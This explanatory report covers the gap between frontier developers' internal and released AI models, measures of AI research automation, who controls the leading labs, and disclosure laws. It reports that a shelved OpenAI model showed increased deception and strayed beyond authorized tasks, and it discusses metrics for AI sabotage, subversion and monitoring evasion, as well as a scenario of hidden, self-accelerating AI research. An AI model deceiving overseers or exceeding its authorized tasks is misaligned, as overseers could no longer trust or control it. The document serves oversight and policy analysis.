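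Better methods explain much of the difference. A developer's algorithmic efficiency is how much capability it gets from each operation its chips perform. *AI Behind Closed Doors* uses an estimate that this efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a developer with methods one year ahead of its rival's but half the compute would have 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the rival's effective compute. Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute from its chips and electricity use, but its methods are harder to observe because they are in its code.

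### Measuring a lead in months

Comparing models directly avoids this problem, and two gaps matter here. The internal gap is the lead of the best unreleased models over the best released ones. The open-weight gap is the lead of the best released closed models, whose weights developers keep private, over the best open-weight models.

Researchers can state either gap in points on a test or in time. Let $L(t)$ be the best score that the leading group has reached by date $t$, and $F(t)$ the best score of the group that follows. The gap in time is

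$$g(t) = t - s, \quad \text{where } s \text{ is the last date on which } L(s) \le F(t)$$

This calculation requires the leaders' full record, which anyone can collect for released closed models. For the internal gap, the record would have to include models that only the developers have tested. Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI co-mathematician, but without an ECI score.

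Someone who can use only open-weight models is behind a developer's own staff by roughly the sum of the two gaps.

### The open-weight gap

Epoch AI calculated the open-weight gap for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average gap was four months by this lenient standard, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

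Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice of test matters. It came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release on the strict test. But the two models could count as level on the lenient test, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap heavily.

The average gap in scores was 8 points. Since late 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points corresponds to about seven months of progress. That is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline figure of four months.

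Other estimates use different tests. CAISI (2026), the US testing body, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap in cybersecurity. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

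| Estimate | Published | Comparison | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI scores | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
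| Raschka | December 2026 | Frontier scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Raschka also put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, so the shortest figure in the table depends on a single model.

The kind of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?* records when closed and open models first passed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public tests.

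Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a question's power to tell strong models apart as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the best models, and $z$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far developers have been able to prepare for the question. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and capability match. On an old public test, most questions are easy and familiar, so leaders and followers both score near the top and the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

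Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.7$ times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla estimates a faster doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would overtake closed models in about eleven months, which is probably a reason to distrust the fitted rates. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

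People who have the weights may also still be unable to run them. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The four-month figure therefore applies to people who rent a large open model from a cloud company or have a lot of hardware of their own.

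### The internal gap

Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for unreleased models. Some guess that these models are about six months ahead of the ones developers sell, but their guesses are based on little evidence beyond what the companies choose to show.

In late 2026 the companies revealed a good deal about what their internal models could do. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. On December 4 OpenAI followed with six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*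 (2026). Some outsiders also had access to such models. A startup called Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

These results are strong evidence that developers have very capable unreleased models, but they do not show how far those models are ahead of released ones. The companies chose the subject and when to announce the results. A proof also does not show how long the company had had the model, how much compute the work took, how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether a released model could have found the same proof.

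Companies sometimes choose to publish worrying results. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported a large jump in the hacking ability of its Mythos model before releasing it. Anthropic could have withheld the result until the release.

The public learned of the problems with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra through the press. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

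OpenAI's tests worked in this case because they stopped a release, but the model can remain on the company's computers. A model that goes beyond its instructions could do more damage there, with access to private code and training runs, than in a customer's chat window.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its staff could therefore have used GPT-6.1 Astra for at least a month before customers got anything newer. This is the minimum internal gap in one case, and the maximum can't be inferred from it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Longer testing protects customers but also extends the time when only the company has the model.

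### Could power build up unseen?

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Charlotte Stix and colleagues published in April 2025, describes what might happen if the internal gap became very large. Researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the developer has good reason to use its best AI to do their work. That AI could help build a better model, which would then take over the research and help build the next one. The developer might keep its best systems internal for as long as it uses them, to avoid helping competitors.

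Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, and that AI researchers raise this to a ninefold gain. A normal year's progress then takes half a year, because $9^{1/2} = 3$. On the exponential curve that Stix and colleagues use, this doubles the rate of progress, although they call it a tripling. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

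All of this could happen through better software on chips the company already has. The company wouldn't need a new data center or a large order of chips, so a government that tracked only compute would get no warning. An executive who used such a system to gain power would also leave fewer records, because fewer people would be involved.

The argument is more convincing about secrecy than about speed. AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas, so a shortage of chips could slow the loop even if the company had a million tireless researchers. Moving chips from customers to research would also cost the company revenue, which investors might notice.

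Developers are also open about automating research. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Outsiders know much less about how far the automation has gone.

### Fourteen ways to measure AI research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to fill this gap. Some track how much of AI R&D is automated, and some track how the automation affects the pace of progress. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

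| Metric | What it would reveal | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Developers, and outside testers with access |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Whether people still improve the results | Whoever runs the trial |
| 3. Staged sabotage | How often a developer's monitoring catches an AI told to undermine research | Developers |
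| 4. Misalignment tests | How prone a model is to deceive or sabotage | Developers and outside testers |
| 5. Compute efficiency | How quickly the compute needed for a given score falls | Developers, though outsiders can estimate it |
| 6. Staff surveys | Which teams AI speeds up, such as safety or training teams | Developers |
| 7. AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as starting a training run | Developers |
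| 8. Researchers' time | Whether people have moved from doing research to directing and checking AI | Developers |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work | How many errors get past review | Developers |
| 10. Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research | Developers |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people are doing the research | Developers, with some public data on staff |
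| 12. Compute by purpose | Whether compute is moving to AI that works inside the company | Developers, with rough outside estimates |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing salaries | Developers |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Developers |

Several measures of how far AI has automated a developer's research are easy to misread on their own. Compute's share of the research budget can rise even if AI has not replaced a single researcher. If a developer spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on other research costs, compute's share is 80%, and doubling the compute spending raises it to 89%. Headcount can instead understate automation. AI may make each researcher more valuable until it can do the whole job, so the number of researchers could keep rising until shortly before it falls sharply.

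The metrics are easier to interpret in combination. If a company used a growing share of its compute for internal AI while its research staff shrank and its AI systems gained permission to start training runs on their own, growth in sales would not explain all three changes. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics lag behind events, and that companies might understate automation to avoid government intervention.

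They rate the data on major decisions and on compute as highly sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect these in confidence, along with data on subversion incidents and compute's share of spending, and perhaps only as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but hide whether one company is pulling ahead of the rest, which is the case that matters most for concentration.

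### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory found no significant acceleration in its own progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

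This is useful evidence against the runaway loop that Stix and colleagues describe, at least for one company up to that date. But a steady index does not show that AI contributed little, because progress might have slowed without it. The 88% could include both changes that an engineer mostly wrote and changes that needed one sentence of instructions. The remaining 12% could be trivial or affect how the next model is trained. Google DeepMind built the index itself, and the figures do not cover who could use its strongest model.

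In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is compatible with the October figures if AI's help grew in the meantime, or if it kept progress on a trend that would otherwise have flattened, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

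### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues list questions that developers should answer about any model they use for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, even if they also sell the model. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

**Capabilities.** Developers would report how their internal models differ from the released ones, how they score on benchmarks of AI research, and what share of internal computing they use. Outsiders could then estimate the gap between internal and released models instead of guessing. But competitors might learn of a new model long before its release, or speed up their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators and auditors first, publishing after a short delay, and reporting compute only in summary form.

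Questions about usage cover what the models do, how long they work without supervision, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers would indicate how much damage an accident could do. They could also expose a company's working methods, or bring public criticism if its models run for days unsupervised. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a broad summary and giving the details to trusted independent assessors, but they accept that this cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation.

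**Safety measures.** A developer would describe its monitoring, how it had tried to defeat that monitoring, and how its models scored on misalignment tests. Outside experts can find weaknesses that employees miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But publishing a description of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get past them, so Charnock and colleagues would publish general training methods and send the details of specific safeguards to assessors through secure channels.

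**Governance.** This covers which uses the company prohibits, what rules its staff follow, how it responds to alarming behavior, and who has access. Information about access would include the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and any access tiers. It would help outsiders judge the risk from insiders and how concentrated control is within the company. The answers might embarrass developers, or developers might avoid examining their own practices closely so that they have nothing bad to report. They could also justify their rules by pointing to a rival with weaker ones. The remedy is again to publish a summary and give details, such as which employees have access, to regulators or to assessors who keep their reviews confidential.

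Charnock and colleagues list four priorities for developers unwilling to answer every question: the behaviors they monitor and their planned responses, the difference between internal and released capabilities, the safety measures in place, and the proportion of training changes that experts review. A developer could cover all four without disclosing how many people can use its strongest model. An approximate number would reveal little to a competitor, so it probably belongs on the list too. Developers would need to count people who can use a version without safeguards separately from those who get a restricted one.

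A report is also hard to verify without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to lie, because California and New York already require some reporting on internal use and a false statement would stay on record. But that is a weak deterrent if nobody can discover that the statement is false. It is safer to have assessors test the internal models themselves, as METR did in 2026 when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable ones. Of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, only SpaceXAI was not included.

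## Who controls the companies

Someone at each developer decides how to use its unreleased models and how much to tell outsiders about them. That person usually reports to a board of directors, which answers to whoever can elect and remove its members. At the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, a small shareholding, or none, can be enough to choose the board.

### Ten votes a share

An ordinary share gives its owner one vote and a slice of the profits. Many technology companies also issue a second class of shares, with the same slice of the profits but ten votes each, and give it to their founders. If a founder owns a fraction $s$ of the equity, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns ordinary shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

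$$v = \frac{10s}{10s + 1 - s}$$

With 10% of the equity, the founder has 52.6% of the votes, enough to win any vote that needs a simple majority. With one eleventh of the equity, about 9.1%, the founder has exactly half the votes, and with 5%, the founder has 34.5%.

Selling new shares can end such a majority. If the company in this example issued a fifth more shares, all of them ordinary, the founder would drop to 8.3% of the equity and 47.6% of the votes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, avoids this by also issuing shares with no votes.

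*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but controls more than half of the votes. He is also the chief executive, so the directors who could dismiss him depend on his votes to keep their own seats. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone and neither is chief executive.

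SpaceX went public in June 2026 with a class of shares that gives Elon Musk extra votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes the listing as concentrating power with him. SpaceX has merged with xAI, the developer of Grok, so whoever controls SpaceX also controls xAI.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic instead relies on a single share. Its filing of October 26, 2026, set out five classes of stock, two of which have only one share each. The seven co-founders hold one of these, the Class F share, through their company Founder LLC. It gives them 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their own stock and keep their say over the Class F share.

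Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A votes. Unlike Zuckerberg, who can win a shareholder vote alone, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, needs the support of three other co-founders to win one this way.

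The co-founders also own Class A shares. After the offering, each held about 3.2% of that class, or 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, they would have 61.3% of all votes (50.1% + 7 × 1.6%).

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, uses the other single share, Class T, to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share controls the other three seats. The trustees, who in October included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors.

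The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. The trust would need directors willing to dismiss him, and might have to replace some of its current directors to get them.

With all the trust's seats filled, the directors it chose would have four of the seven votes, a majority. One of those seats was empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie under the rules then in force, unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job.

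The trust's power also has a limit that is not visible in the share classes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) had described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use, but loops found no such power in the company's charter and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which was still private.

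Some decisions need the founders' support, and others require notice to the trust. The founders can block a merger, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the structure also makes a hostile takeover harder. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Notice doesn't let the trust veto a transfer, but it gives the trust time to act through its directors.

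The founders' majority can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace all of it at one annual meeting.

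### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's structure dates from October 2025, when it reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the equity, and Microsoft had about 27%.

Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the foundation's, but the foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release. At the time of the agreement, however, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, which they were supposed to hold to account.

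The agreement may not last. One observer told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can get the chief executive dismissed | Who else can block decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share decides the rest | The board, whose majority the trust can replace | Any four co-founders can defeat a merger |
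| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | The board, though Musk is the chief executive | Musk, on matters where his votes are enough |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with a narrow majority for Page and Brin | The board, which Page and Brin can replace together | Page and Brin, if they agree |
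| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority | The board, though Zuckerberg elects it | Zuckerberg |

### Influence without votes

OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. None of them could outvote the directors, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers and its staff.

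In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, and certain rights to consultation or exclusive terms. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Some partners also got sensitive technical and business information that competitors could not see.

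The staff worried mainly about competition. They thought the partnerships might make it expensive for a developer to change cloud companies, or leave other developers short of computing power. They presented these as possible effects, not proven harm. A partner that a developer cannot do without could also influence what the developer does with its models, whether or not competition suffers.

As part of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which left OpenAI freer to choose other suppliers. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

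Anthropic's contracts became partly public when it filed to list its shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits attached to the filing. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Both companies hold mostly Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but generally no votes.

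A revenue target can affect a decision about a model without Google asking for anything. If Anthropic considered delaying a profitable release for safety reasons, it would have to weigh the funding it might lose. This pressure is probably modest for now, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

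Broadcom has influence as a lender. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash as payment for renting out its chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, compounded quarterly, but those issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract carry 13%. If Anthropic owed the full amount for a year, the interest would be about $3.9 billion at 9% and $5.7 billion at 13%.

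The number of such partners has also grown. AMD, Broadcom and TSMC joined Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic's private share sale, and the six paid $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal. With more suppliers, Anthropic depends less on any one of them. But all six make money when AI companies buy more chips or cloud services, so they would have a common interest in opposing a slowdown.

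The public cannot judge how strong most of this influence is. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, including Google's revenue targets, the capacity figures behind Amazon's funding, and several of the prices at which debt converts into shares. US rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and not material to investors. Such a term could still matter to a regulator who wants to know why a developer refused to delay a model.

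### What New York will record

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer that registers in New York will also have to disclose some of its owners under section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only current owners of 50% or more.

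While the company is private, the founder with 10% of the equity and 52.6% of the votes appears on its list as the owner of a 10% interest, but the list need not mention the votes. Once the company goes public, the founder stays on the list if "interest" means votes but drops off if it means equity. Section 1428 does not define the word, so the person who controls the company could disappear from New York's records on the day it goes public.

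The lower threshold can miss people too. A founder with 4.9% of the equity in ten-vote shares would have 34% of the votes. With twenty votes a share, the same stake would give a majority, and even a private developer might not have to name the founder.

At the offering price, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or roughly $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue, so both stakes were above 5%. Each co-founder owned between 3.6% and 3.7% of Class A shares before the offering, so none individually reached the 5% threshold.

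| Holder | On the list if the developer is private? | On the list if it is public? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with 10% of the equity in ten-vote shares | Yes | Only if votes count |
| Amazon or Google, at Anthropic | Yes | No |
| One Anthropic co-founder | No | No |
| Founder LLC | Only if votes count | Only if votes count |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Probably not | Probably not |

If Anthropic had stayed private, a list based on equity would have included two investors with almost no votes and omitted the seven people who hold a majority of the votes. As a public company, it may have nobody to list. The trust would probably be missing in either case, because its share only lets it choose most of the board and carries no claim on profits or vote on ordinary matters.

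OpenAI would have to name the foundation and Microsoft if it were still private in January and their stakes were similar to those of 2025. Microsoft could be listed as the larger owner, even though the foundation appoints the directors. Altman had no equity at the time of the restructuring, so he would not be on the list if that were still true.

The rules are also unclear about subsidiaries. The 5% rule applies if the developer "or the ultimate parent" is privately held, and the 50% rule applies if either is publicly traded. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary of a public company, so both rules could apply to it. Under either rule, Google could name only its parent, and New York would learn nothing about Page and Brin.

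A developer must renew its statement every two years, and must also update it if ownership of a frontier model changes hands or the statement's information changes materially. But a change of control may not alter that information. If Anthropic's founders lost their special share, an equity-based list would stay the same, and the company could argue that it had nothing to update.

New York could fix some of these problems without a new law, because the office that administers the section can decide what else the statement must contain. It could ask for each owner's share of the votes and the names of anyone entitled to appoint directors. The public might not see the answers, however. The office must publish a list, without contact details, of the developers that have filed, but the text does not expressly require it to publish their owners.

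Leaving out an owner would also cost a developer little. The civil penalty is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, in addition to any other penalties under the same article. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### What securities filings add

Public companies already disclose much of what New York leaves out, which may be why the state requires so little of public developers. Under US securities rules, someone with the power to vote a share counts as its beneficial owner, even if another person gets the profits. Shareholders must generally report holdings above 5% of a class of voting shares, and companies must describe the rights of each class.

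Anthropic's listing made it much easier to see who controls the company, even if it leaves New York's list empty. On October 7, loops still called for the company to publish its trust agreement. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits. The filing also disclosed that Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares belonging to charitable funds, under agreements that the funds cannot revoke.

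Those shares are only about 2% of his holding, but the method could matter more elsewhere. *Misalignment Under the Radar* describes nine ways companies can separate votes from ownership without issuing a second class of common stock. They include irrevocable proxies like Amodei's, side agreements with favored shareholders, and "golden shares", which give their holder special powers. A private developer could use any of these without telling the public, and a list of 5% owners might not reveal it.

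So the worst gap is at private developers. New York's lower threshold gives the public or the regulator more names at these companies, but few of the contracts and voting rules needed to determine who has control.

### A map of decisions

A full account of shares and votes would show only who controls the board, and directors do not approve every training run or decide which employees can use a model without safeguards. For these decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish a "governance map" showing who holds each important power, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override.

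They suggest starting with three decisions: beginning a training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. An entry might name the research director who can start the largest training runs, the safety chief who can stop them, and the chief executive who can overrule the safety chief but must then inform the board. Publishing this would reveal little about how the company builds its models.

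Ownership records do not show who has the authority to make decisions within a company. Two companies with the same shareholders could have different rules for releasing a model, with one letting its chief executive release it alone and the other requiring a second signature. A change in these rules can concentrate control even if ownership stays the same.

A company can also draw up a map that barely reflects how it works. An executive may have formal authority to stop a training run but know that using it would end their career. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want developers to state when each arrangement took effect, how many decisions changed after an objection, and whether anyone has used the power to stop or tested it in front of an independent observer. They would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an honest answer.

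Even a power that has been tested may fail when more is at stake. A map of who controlled OpenAI in November 2023 would have correctly shown that the board could dismiss the chief executive, but not that Microsoft and the staff could get him back within a week.

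## What developers must disclose and how it can be checked

A governance map is useful only if developers publish it and somebody can check it. Most of what outsiders know about frontier developers comes from the companies themselves, and many now disclose less than they used to. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosures. Of these laws, only Illinois's will require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

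### What companies publish by choice

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have measured voluntary disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company disclosed how much compute it used to train its main model and where it got the training data.

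Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Only 30% agreed, compared with 74% in 2024, according to the project's website. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for Anthropic, xAI and four others of the 13 companies in the index.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69, which the paper rounds to 40 and the website to 41. This drop of 17 points exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the two editions scored different companies. Four of the 13 were new in 2025, and they did badly: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average of the other nine was

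$$\frac{13 \times 40.69 - (32 + 26 + 14 + 14)}{9} \approx 49$$

The same nine developers had averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by 6 points. It would have fallen further if two of them, IBM and Writer, had not improved a great deal. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Index's history. The other seven lost about 15 points on average. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French developer Mistral 37.

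Wan and colleagues also changed the indicators, making several stricter and adding new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, so a company could lose points while publishing exactly what it had before. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Transparency therefore probably fell, but the Index can't show by how much.

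Companies disclose least about their training data, their training compute, how their models are used and what effects they have. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size. Companies publish more about their tests of capabilities and risks, though often in too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, which would help outsiders judge whether a high score reflects ability or familiarity with the test material.

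Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, publicity will not lead them to disclose much more.

### Four legal regimes

The California Legislature similarly found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, that some developers were not voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public. The bill became the model for the other two states.

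SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about it, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage risks from internal use. With each new release, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

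California's Office of Emergency Services receives two further kinds of report, which the public cannot obtain through a records request. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law lets officials pass incident reports on to the legislature but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries, so legislators may never see the only regular reports on models that the public can't use.

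Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but said its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final, amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must register and disclose some of their owners.

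The original bill would have let New York's attorney general read each company's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final law, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules, so New York can tighten its requirements without passing another law.

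Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Large developers must register and name some of their owners from January 2027, as in New York, and publish their frameworks from January 2028. Illinois also requires the annual audits.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety framework and, when they put a model on the market, send regulators a detailed report on its capabilities and test results.

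| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ for systemic risk |
| Main public documents | Safety framework, release reports | Same as California | Same, plus an audit report with redactions | Summary of training content |
| What the regulator receives | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Same, plus some owners' names | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Framework, incident reports, and a detailed report on each marketed model |
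| Regular reports on internal use | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | Quarterly summary | Covered by the framework |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the harm |
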